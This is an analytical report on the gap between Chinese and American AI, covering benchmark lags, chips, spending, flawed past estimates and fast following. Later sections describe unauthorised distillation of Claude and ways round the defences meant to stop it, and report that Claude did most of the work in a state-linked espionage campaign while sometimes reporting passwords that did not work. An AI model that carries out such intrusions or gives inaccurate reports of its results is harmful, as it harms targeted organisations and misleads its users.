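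The joint test of K3 by Britain's AISI and America's CAISI seems at first to contradict this. On the simulated corporate network that AISI had used before, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models completed it in six and seven. AISI and CAISI called K3's performance "significantly below" the frontier.

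A model can score far below the frontier and be only a few months behind it if the frontier has moved quickly. GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.6 from February. By the end of May, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released models that scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2 on the test of browser attacks, and Mythos Preview scored well over twice as high. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes K3's results as consistent with AISI's range of four to seven months, although the testers themselves did not give a lag for K3.

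The assessors were right to be careful, because K3's overall hacking score is based only on the browser test. The way K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run. Results on the browser test also vary slightly each time. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later.

### Chips and money

Inputs such as compute are less direct evidence of the gap, but they may indicate how it will change. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American AI companies have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. The estimate includes the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

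Other counts give very different ratios. The careers charity 80,000 Hours also puts the US lead in compute in use at 16 times, but says the United States makes about 50 times as much computing power as China. China uses far more than it makes because its companies buy, smuggle and rent American chips. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, says in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) that China makes about 4% as many chips as Nvidia. That would be 25 Nvidia chips for every Chinese one, which fits a ratio of 50 if the average Chinese chip is half as powerful.

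Sullivan added that smuggling and remote access raise China's effective share to nearly 40%. That implies a ratio of about 2.5 to one, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. He may have compared all the chips in China with Nvidia's output, rather than comparing the leading AI companies on each side, but the newspaper does not explain the calculation.

The estimated lead depends on which compute ratio an analyst uses. The Institute for Progress calculated that 16 times the compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. At that rate, a ratio of 2.5 would produce a lead of about four months, and a ratio of 50 would produce a lead of about 18 months. The lead on tests is shorter than 13 months, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models.

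The measured gap in spending depends just as heavily on what the analyst counts. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* describes a report by researchers linked to the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank. Counting only the capital spending of big technology companies, the researchers estimate that China will spend about one-eighth as much as the United States in 2026. Counting all AI-related spending, including the training and running of models, they estimate $220 billion for China and $840 billion for the United States, or about one-quarter as much. Presumably a larger share of China's spending than of US spending comes from outside the big companies.

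Neither fraction measures what the money buys. Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best American chips, and according to Tom's Hardware, an upcoming chip from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, is one twenty-fifth as fast as Nvidia's Rubin when both run models at low precision. Stanford's figure of $285.9 billion for American private investment also leaves out government money, which plays a larger part in China.

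### The latest figures side by side

| Gap | Date | What it compares | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3% | October 2026 | Performance of the top models, by Bloomberg Intelligence's measure | China Daily |
| 65 points to 47 | Late November 2026 | Best American and Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index | Tom's Hardware |
| 4–7 months | Mid-2026 | Open-weight and closed models at hacking | AISI |
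| 6 months | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models overall | CAISI |
| 6–7 months | Autumn 2026 | Chinese and American models overall | ChinaTalk |
| Up to 9 months | Late November 2026 | A projection for Chinese models | Tom's Hardware |
| About 16 times | Autumn 2026 | Compute available to the top companies | ChinaTalk |
| One-eighth | 2026 | Capital spending of big technology companies | The Korea Times |
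| One-quarter | 2026 | All AI-related spending | The Korea Times |

The best-supported estimate of the gap is six to seven months. Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch found a lag of that size between Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3, Z.ai's August model. Sullivan also puts the gap at about six months. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that it was only two to three months, but the broad tests don't support a figure that low.

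The nine-month lag in the latest models is a forecast, and nobody has measured it. Tom's Hardware starts from a September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and expects the gap to grow as the United States restricts chip rentals in Asia and American companies make their models harder to copy. It also cites a report that Z.ai had delayed its next releases for lack of chips. The forecast is plausible, but averaging it with the measured lags would be a mistake.

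### Unreleased models

All of these lags count from release dates, so they leave out the time for which companies keep their models private. If both sides waited equally long, the delays would cancel out. If not, the correction is:

true lag = measured lag + American delay − Chinese delay

ChinaTalk argues that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds two months to the American lead. If the measured lag is six and a half months, the true lag would be eight and a half.

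The two months are the author's personal estimate, and the Chinese delay could also grow. A company that lacks the chips to serve millions of customers might release a finished model late, which would make China look further behind than it is. A government could also tell a company to keep a model secret. Public tests cannot detect unreleased models, just as American analysts in the 1950s could not count missiles in parts of Siberia that no aircraft had photographed. But Chinese companies have strong reasons to release good models quickly, since they need customers and investors, so a large hidden Chinese lead seems unlikely.

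### Open-weight models as a stand-in for China

Several of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, and reporters often treat the result as the gap between China and the United States. This works for most purposes, since Epoch AI found that the two gaps were very similar up to the end of 2025. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight, while the leading American ones were closed.

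The substitution fails when China's best model is closed. Alibaba has usually not released the weights of its largest models, which it calls Max. Its Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.6 on Epoch's index in May 2026. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, CAISI described it as probably the best open-weight model, but it scored 152.0. By Epoch's rule, the open-weight frontier was 6.9 months behind on the day GLM-5.2 was released, and the Chinese frontier was 6.1 months behind. The margins of error on the two scores overlap, so the difference may not be real, but it could grow if more Chinese companies stop publishing their weights. Alibaba's larger Qwen 4 model is already closed, according to Tom's Hardware.

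American companies publish weights too. Tom's Hardware reports that by late November a small open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines had matched a similar one from Alibaba. China still had the best large open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. If an American company overtakes it, analysts will be able to learn from the lag of open-weight models how far behind the frontier anyone with enough computers can be, but they will learn almost nothing about China from it.

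## Why have estimates of the AI gap been wrong?

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by 4 to 14 months on Epoch AI's index. Public estimates of the gap ranged from zero to three years. Some people overestimated it and then underestimated it within about a year, so a fixed bias, such as contempt for Chinese engineers or fear of them, is unlikely to fully explain the errors.

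### Eric Schmidt's changing figures

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, has commented on the gap unusually often. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, so he was better informed than most commentators. In November 2017 he predicted that the United States would keep its lead for five years and that China would catch up "extremely quickly", according to the World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017).

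Before the 2024 election, Schmidt told TIME that he had just visited China for the first time in three years and thought it was two to three years behind. Estimates of that size were common after October 2022, when Washington introduced its first controls on exports of advanced chips. Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts then put the American lead at three years or more. Schmidt later explained that he and others had expected software to leak but thought they could hold China back by restricting its access to hardware.

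By the time he gave that explanation at Harvard in November 2024, he had already changed his mind. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported that he now thought the United States was falling behind. He also told Bloomberg, apparently around the same time, that he had been wrong about a lag of two to two and a half years. CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* quotes him saying that China had released rivals to the best American models "in the last couple of weeks".

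In spring 2026, Eric Schmidt said that China was within six months of the US, and that a year earlier he had thought it was one to two years behind. A transcript appears in Meaning in History's *AI Could Be Dangerous, So It's Best To Give Total Control*, a post on a partisan blog. This recollection is hard to reconcile with his remarks in November 2024. It also conflicts with Mint's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt feels US is lagging in the AI race*, which reports him saying in September 2025 that he had thought the two countries were competing "at the peer level".

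Schmidt's figure of two to three years was roughly twice the longest lag that Epoch AI measured. In November 2024 he underestimated the lag, which never fell below four months. If he did say one to two years in 2025, that was probably too long again. His 2017 forecast looks better, because the American lead was still clear five years later and then shrank fast, but it is hard to score because he did not define catching up. He seems to have relied on visits, conversations and the latest releases. An analyst who had repeated one test every few months would have had less reason to reverse their estimate so often.

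### What DeepSeek achieved

DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", which divides most of them among many small networks and uses only a few of these networks for each token, or fragment of text. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion parameters, so training needs much less computing than the model's size suggests. DeepSeek also sped up training by doing much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives scores close to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models, though V3 was slightly behind Sonnet on engineering tasks.

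R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, a model of the same kind that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. On mathematics problems, a simple program checked whether each final answer was correct and rewarded the model accordingly. The training method then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

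advantage = (reward for this answer − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 answers were right and earned one point each, a right answer would have an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training made the model more likely to write working that led to above-average answers, without anyone writing out solutions for it to copy. The accuracy of an experimental version, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. R1-Zero's working was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added some conversational examples when it trained R1.

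### What the $6 million covered

The well-known cost figure comes from the technical report on DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek multiplied the total hours its Nvidia H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip.

| Stage of training V3 | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
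| Final adjustments | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

According to the same page of the report, the total leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, the purchase of the chips, and the training that turned V3 into R1, though people often quote the figure as R1's cost. The final adjustments to V3 used reasoning examples from an R1-series model, and the table has no separate entry for making that model.

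The reported 2.8 million hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas for the computing a model of this size should need and got about 2.5 million. The mistake was to compare the cost of one training run with a company's whole budget. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 290 times as much as the V3 run. That isn't the true cost of V3 either, because DeepSeek also used the servers for other research and for its customers, and shared them with High-Flyer, an investment firm that used them for trading.

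Even comparisons between single training runs varied widely. The *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) put V3's cost at one-fiftieth that of comparable models, which implies that they cost about $280 million each. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta that performed similarly or worse. Llama took 30.84 million GPU hours, 11 times as many as V3, and used better chips. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 would have cost about a fifth as much.

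Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude, and his essay argues for tighter chip controls, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. He thought V3 was on an existing trend. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came roughly a year after the American models he had in mind, and he judged it weak enough to need only half as much computing. Together, these factors give an expected saving of eightfold, more than V3's fivefold saving over a $30 million model.

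The argument depends on the fourfold rate, which he called a guess. His team's 2020 estimate was 1.68-fold a year. At that rate the expected saving would be only about 3.4-fold, and V3 would be well ahead of the trend. He was probably right that the rate had risen since 2020, but outsiders could not check by how much.

### From "years behind" to "caught up"

Nvidia's shares fell by 17% on 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any American company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Some investors presumably thought that if DeepSeek needed so few chips, other companies would soon buy fewer. Amodei expected those companies to spend the savings on training better models. The evidence since then favours him. 80,000 Hours reports that Amazon expects to be short of computing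 power for its customers this year and next.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", and many people concluded that China had caught up, which was partly true. R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, as summarised in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. But Amodei wrote that V3, the model underneath R1, was close in performance to American models seven to ten months older.

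Amodei also had a good explanation for R1's stronger results. American companies had only just begun to train models to reason with reinforcement learning and were still spending little on it, so any company with a good base model could make large gains by spending a little more. The gap narrowed for a while on mathematics and coding competitions, where a program can check the answers, but Amodei expected it to widen again as spending rose.

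Amodei later told ChinaTalk that many commentators had not followed the earlier falls in AI costs. They first noticed when a Chinese company was involved, and then perhaps interpreted the low cost through a stereotype of cheap Chinese goods. Someone who had tracked the trend would have better understood what V3's low cost meant.

### Kimi K3 and the reports that followed

The reaction to Kimi K3 in July 2026 was similar. Axios declared that China had erased America's lead. Chow wrote in the South China Morning Post that, after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba, the lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks for the first time. Alibaba owns the newspaper, as the article discloses. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on".

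Part of the correction came about a week after K3's release, when AISI and CAISI published K3's poor hacking results. Epoch AI's later scores placed K3 about four months behind. By late November, Tom's Hardware was warning of a gap that might reach nine months. The measured lag was still only six or seven months, so the headlines changed much more than the measurements during this period.

The swings occur in China too. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that some people there called Anthropic's Mythos model a "reverse DeepSeek". A few weeks earlier, Stanford's AI Index had declared the performance gap "effectively closed".

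The table compares these estimates with measurements from about the same time. The comparisons for 2023 to 2025 are rough because they use Epoch AI's range for the whole period. The table includes a figure from Graylin's essay *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, which argues for narrower chip controls.

| Who | When | Estimated lag | Measured lag | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | Before the 2024 election | 24–36 months | At most 14 months | Too long |
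| Schmidt | November 2024 | None, with China ahead | At least 4 months | Too short |
| Amodei, on V3 | January 2025 | 7–10 months | 4–14 months, average 7 | Little or none |
| Schmidt, as he recalled it | 2025 | 12–24 months | 4–14 months, average 7 | Probably too long |
| Graylin | Spring 2026 | 2–3 months | 6–8 months | Too short |
| Schmidt | Spring 2026 | Under 6 months | 6–8 months | Slightly too short |
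| Chow | July 2026 | Weeks | 3–5 months, for K3 | Too short |

These prominent estimates are not a random sample, but they suggest that since late 2024 commentators have underestimated China's lag more often than they have overestimated it. A constant estimate of seven months would have been more accurate than most of these estimates.

### Inputs mistaken for results

An analyst who looked only at computing power in late 2026 would have estimated that China was about 13 months behind, roughly twice the measured lag. This mistake can explain an estimate of one year, but not one of two or three years.

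Changes in the lag are even harder to infer from chips. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that DeepSeek had between a third and a half as many chips as a major American company, and he expected export controls to widen the difference greatly. He was right, and the leading American companies' advantage in compute is now about 16 to one. At the Institute for Progress's rate, an increase in the ratio from 2.5 to 16 should have added more than eight months to the lag. But Amodei put the lag at seven to ten months for V3, and it is now six or seven months.

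The comparison is loose, because one ratio covers a single company and the other covers two groups of companies, and new chips take time to produce new models. Still, it is a reason not to claim that the lag has changed every time chips are shipped across a border.

People made the same mistake in reverse with the $6 million figure. They treated the low training cost as evidence of superior ability, but it is little indication of how good the finished model is.

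### One release mistaken for a whole industry

China's best model is a reasonable measure of its lag if the question is which country has the best model, but it is a poor guide to the rest of China's industry. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, and no one could have inferred this from K3's coding scores. Graylin adds that Americans tend to see Chinese AI as one state-directed project, when the companies mostly compete with each other. He thinks neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025.

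The timing of the estimates probably matters more. Suppose a Chinese company matches a four-month-old American model, and no Chinese company improves on it for three months. The lag grows from four months on the day of the release to seven months just before the next one, and averages five and a half. But journalists write about the gap when a Chinese model comes out, so readers mostly hear about it at its smallest. A major American release can then produce articles about a widening gap, even if both countries are improving at the same rate as before.

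This pattern fits 2026 well, but it does not explain the estimates of a two- or three-year gap, which people made before Chinese models attracted much attention.

### Constraints that left other routes open

The chip controls did constrain Chinese companies. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the bans on advanced chips were the problem and that money had "never been the problem". Schmidt wrongly assumed that a shortage of the best chips would stop China from making near-frontier models by other means.

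DeepSeek made better use of the chips it had. Its H800s calculated as fast as Nvidia's H100s but exchanged data more slowly, so its engineers arranged the training so that most of the communication happened during calculation. Other companies rented chips abroad, smuggled them or bought gaming cards that fell just under the export limits. They also used distillation. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half the gap, as much as having four times as many chips would. American analysts had made a similar mistake when they assumed that known uranium reserves limited the Soviet bomb programme.

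After DeepSeek, many people overcorrected and concluded that the export controls had failed. Amodei replied that the controls could not have been expected to keep out a few tens of thousands of chips, and that a million would be much harder to smuggle. Some of DeepSeek's chips were also legal when Nvidia sold them, because the United States did not ban the H800 until October 2023. A good model trained on those chips is weak evidence about whether the later ban works. The better test of the controls is how much further behind China is than it would be without them, which leaderboards cannot measure.

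### Laboratories, chip sellers and advocates

People with money or policies at stake often choose the estimate that suits them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants to sell chips to China, says the country is "nanoseconds" behind and that the controls have cost his company the Chinese market. Amodei, whose company benefits if Chinese rivals have fewer chips, described a larger gap that the controls could preserve. Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China and favours narrower controls, puts the lag at two to three months. He accuses American laboratories and investors of exaggerating the race to get lighter regulation and more public money.

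However, people's interests are a poor guide to whose estimates were accurate. Amodei's figure was close to Epoch AI's average. David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI, said the United States was six to nine months ahead, which was also about right. He held stakes in hundreds of AI-related companies and wanted to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales.

Schmidt's case also counts against self-interest as a simple explanation for the wrong estimates. He had supported the chip controls, and UDN's *Google前執行長：儘管技術落後美國六個月 但大陸正贏得AI大戰*, an article from a Taiwanese news site, reports that he owns about 1% of Anthropic. But these interests don't easily explain why he first said China was two to three years behind, then that it was ahead, and then that it was six months behind.

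Interests seem to affect the conclusions people draw from the gap more than their estimates of it. Sacks cited a lead of six to nine months to argue that every month counted. 80,000 Hours accepts a lead of about six months and argues that this is enough for the United States to slow down if it stops China from renting and copying American technology. Dünya's *Google'ın eski CEO'sundan yapay zeka uyarısı* reports that Schmidt also accepts six months but says the United States is already losing because Chinese companies give their models away. A more precise measurement would not settle their disagreement about what a six-month lead is worth.

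### How far the missile gap is a good comparison

*Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, argues that the missile gap is a better analogy for DeepSeek than Sputnik. Launching the first satellite took one invention, whereas a missile force depended on production, much as the benefits of AI depend on spreading it through an economy. The report also notes that American leaders had bad data about Soviet missiles, and quotes President Lyndon Johnson's 1967 admission that "we were harboring fears we didn't need to harbor". The company thinks Chinese advances, real or imagined, are similarly encouraging American spending on AI.

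The resemblance is strongest for inputs, because chips, like missile factories, show only what a rival could make. Chips are also hard to count. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, but he was not certain of this and corrected his earlier statement that they were all H100s.

The comparison with the missile gap fails for the models themselves, because anyone with enough chips can download V3 and test it, while nobody could borrow a Soviet missile and fire it. Satellites did not settle the missile question until late 1961, more than four years after the first Soviet test, whereas the government tests of K3 took about a week. This probably explains why errors about the AI gap have been smaller. The agencies overestimated Soviet launchers by a factor of at least 35, while Schmidt's estimate before the 2024 election was wrong by a factor of about two.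 Most estimates of the AI gap have also had the right country in front, whereas Americans in 1960 feared that they were behind when they were ahead.

Tests do not measure how many copies of a model an army runs or what it uses them for. An analyst with excellent benchmark results could therefore assess a military AI system accurately but misjudge how many copies are in use, as the American agencies did with the Soviet missile. JPMorganChase points out that the governments and companies have little reason to disclose their progress or difficulties.

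In May 2025, Recorded Future estimated the lag at three to six months and said it was shortening. That range was slightly below Epoch AI's average of seven months, and the lag has not clearly shortened since. But the company gave a date, a range and a method, so readers can now check its estimate.

### Forecasts of AI progress itself

Forecasters have also misjudged how fast AI as a whole would improve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, to estimate the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave about 2%, and the experts about 9%. Models from OpenAI and Google reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, including this one, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability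 of about 10%, and the experts about 25%. Four related questions are a small sample, but both groups clearly expected slower progress.

Some people in the industry may have erred in the other direction. In January 2025 Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. That forecast still has a year left, so nobody can judge it yet.

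These errors affect estimates of the gap because a six-month lag represents twice the difference in capability if the leader progresses twice as fast. A planner who correctly estimated that China was six months behind, but expected slower progress than occurred, would underestimate the difference between the two countries' models.

### Practices that would have reduced the errors

The simplest way to improve these estimates is to give a range, a date and a measure. "Two to three years behind" could refer to chips, models or the whole economy. A more useful estimate would have been, with 80% confidence, that on 1 January 2024 the best Chinese model's score on a named index would match that of an American model from, say, six to 18 months earlier. Schmidt could then have revised the range when the index moved, and would have had less reason to change his mind after two impressive releases.

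Evaluators should also use tests that developers have never seen, since DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked much closer to the frontier in the results the company chose to report than in CAISI's tests. But private tests have to come from someone readers can trust. Amodei cited Anthropic's internal evaluations as evidence that Claude was still well ahead of DeepSeek's V3, but outsiders could not repeat them, and Anthropic was DeepSeek's competitor.

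An estimate of chip holdings, model capability or military use does not imply the other two, so making each estimate separately would have prevented several of the worst inferences. In January 2025, an analyst could have written that DeepSeek had tens of thousands of chips, that V3 was seven to ten months behind, and that there was little public evidence about military use.

The AI model a military uses may differ a lot from the best one available. Graylin cites reports that American forces planned their operations in Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old, because approving a model for classified work can take over a year. If that is correct, the delay inside the American military was about three times as long as the country's lead over China. Graylin thinks Chinese agencies approve models faster, but a comparison would require knowing the age of the models Chinese units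 use.

Scoring past estimates would show whose estimates deserve attention. If an analyst gives 80% ranges, about four in five should contain the figure that evaluators later measure. The score also has to penalise wide ranges, because a lag of "zero to three years" would have been right every time since 2023 but useless to a government deciding whether to tighten chip controls. A reader in early 2025 who knew that Schmidt's last two estimates had been wrong in opposite directions would have had good reason to give the next one little weight.

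## What do weaker actors gain from AI built by stronger ones?

The best Chinese models are only six or seven months behind the best American ones, partly because Chinese companies can learn from American work. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without that help. Iran and most criminal groups do not train frontier models, but they can use those that others sell or give away.

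### Fast following

Fast following means keeping close to a leader by using what the leader has already proved, published, sold or failed to protect. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to cyclists who ride just behind another rider and so face less wind.

The easiest thing for a weaker actor to learn from a stronger one is that something can be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a breakthrough at one company can lead others to try to reproduce it. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. Knowledge also spreads when researchers gossip or change jobs.

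Waiting also makes training material cheaper. The leading companies pay a premium for new training data and practice tasks, and ChinaTalk reports that sellers often offer the same material to more buyers at lower prices months later. Chips are harder to get, but Chinese companies have smuggled some and rented others abroad.

Some followers steal AI secrets, though they can download open-weight models without stealing anything. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

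### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is an ordinary technique. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the Allen Institute for AI used it to build the open-weight model Olmo 3, and that developers can target a particular skill by choosing which questions to ask the stronger model. The dispute is about companies that distill other companies' models without permission. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all considered this a breach of their terms of service, a milder charge than theft.

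Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. The February figures below come from its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The June figure comes from a letter to two senators, described in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. The September figures come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

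| Accused company | Date of accusation | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | – |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | – |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | 22 April–5 June |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | Over 151 million | May–July |
| Moonshot AI | September 2026 | Over 23 million | May–July |
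| DeepSeek | September 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | September 2026 | Over 3.4 million | June–July |

If both figures for Alibaba are right, its operators averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day up to 5 June and at least 2.2 million a day afterwards. Either they sped up, even though Anthropic's accusation became public in late June, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

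Anthropic also accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding its own customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* puts the number of forwarded questions at almost 300,000 over ten days. If the accusation is true, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service then may have been testing Claude instead. A tester who runs the downloaded weights avoids this problem.

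In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

The denials have come mostly from the Chinese government. Its embassy in Washington called a White House version of the charge "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry found no basis for it in fact or law. The accused companies have said much less. None of the three Anthropic named in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba had not answered the state-run Global Times in June. *Anthropic's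 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quotes Tian Feng, who once ran a research institute at SenseTime. He called distillation common practice and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later.

Anthropic is not a neutral source either. It competes with these companies, it asked Congress for stricter chip controls in its letter, and outsiders cannot inspect its records. But OpenAI told a House committee much the same about DeepSeek, according to Just Security. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) also found that Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 describe how researchers distil leading models, including without permission. The copying very probably happened, but it is harder to say how much it helped, because the number of exchanges does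 not measure what a model learned from them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that the result also depends on how much computing power the copier has for training.

### Where the 13 to 14 months come from

ChinaTalk's calculation is a simple sum:

lag without fast following = measured lag + time gained by following

The measured lag is about seven months. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation saves Chinese companies about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk starts from this estimate but suspects that the full benefit is a little larger, because followers also gain from cheaper data, published methods and theft. Adding this benefit to the measured lag gives a total of 13 to 14 months.

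The 6.5 months is half of the 13-month lead that the institute expects from 16 times as much compute, and the other half is very close to the measured lag. This match is encouraging but depends heavily on the ratio of 16. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the United States' compute advantage at only about fivefold. At the institute's rate of a little over three months per doubling, that would produce a lead of about 7.5 months, and following would be worth only about one month. However, the lower ratio appears to cover whole countries, and the ratio between the leading companies is more relevant to frontier models.

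The estimate that distillation cancels half the lead is the weakest input. ChinaTalk calls the evidence for it scarce. Some of it comes from experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on the answers of its own R1. These experiments may exaggerate what an outsider can gain, because DeepSeek could collect R1's full reasoning, whereas a company that copies Claude without permission has to work around Claude's defences.

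Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, says in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* that the American lead is six to nine months and might be closer to 18 without distillation. That would mean distillation has shortened the lead by nine to 12 months. Anthropic has an interest in a high figure because it wants the government to act. Sasha Baker, his counterpart at OpenAI, puts the lead at around six months and says China has enough talent to build very capable models without distillation.

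ChinaTalk doubts the claim that Chinese companies keep up by using their chips more efficiently, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and should find more improvements, and Chinese discoveries help American companies too. All these estimates assume that Chinese companies would have worked the same way if they had been unable to copy. They might instead have put more people and chips into original research, and the lag might have been shorter than 13 months.

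A better test may come soon, because Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users and try to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If the defences hold and ChinaTalk is right, the lag should grow over the next year or so. A steady lag would be harder to interpret, because the defences might have let some data through. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In programming, the customer can still see the code and most of the actions that produced it, so a follower can copy those and run tests to check the results.

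### How the leader's releases set the follower's pace

A company can usually distil only a model it can access. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The seven companies that Anthropic accused in September had mostly targeted its generally available models rather than Mythos, which is more restricted.

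This gives the leader some control over the follower's speed. Suppose an American company releases a model as soon as it is finished, and a Chinese company that depends entirely on copying matches it six months later. If the American company instead holds the model back for six months, the Chinese company matches it 12 months after completion. A real follower does some of its own research while it waits, so it might match the model nine months after completion. The delay would then have increased the true lag from six months to nine. Anyone who counted from the release date would see a lag of only three months and might conclude that China was catching up.

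ChinaTalk uses this reasoning to argue that the United States could safety-test models longer before release without losing its lead. The argument holds only to the extent that followers depend on the leader, and nobody has measured that dependence well. Chhabra points out that followers also still need chips to train and run whatever they copy.

### Hackers with someone else's model

An actor can also gain by using a stronger side's AI directly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to try to spy on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state. By its account, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people made only four to six important decisions in each campaign. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also sometimes reported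 passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

Several security researchers doubted this account. They complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other defenders confirm it, and some found it odd that hackers were getting so much more from these models than professionals were. The story also advertised Claude's abilities. The share of 80 to 90% is hard to interpret because it does not distinguish thousands of routine steps from the few that required skill. The group relied mostly on publicly available hacking tools, which suggests it gained speed rather than new methods.

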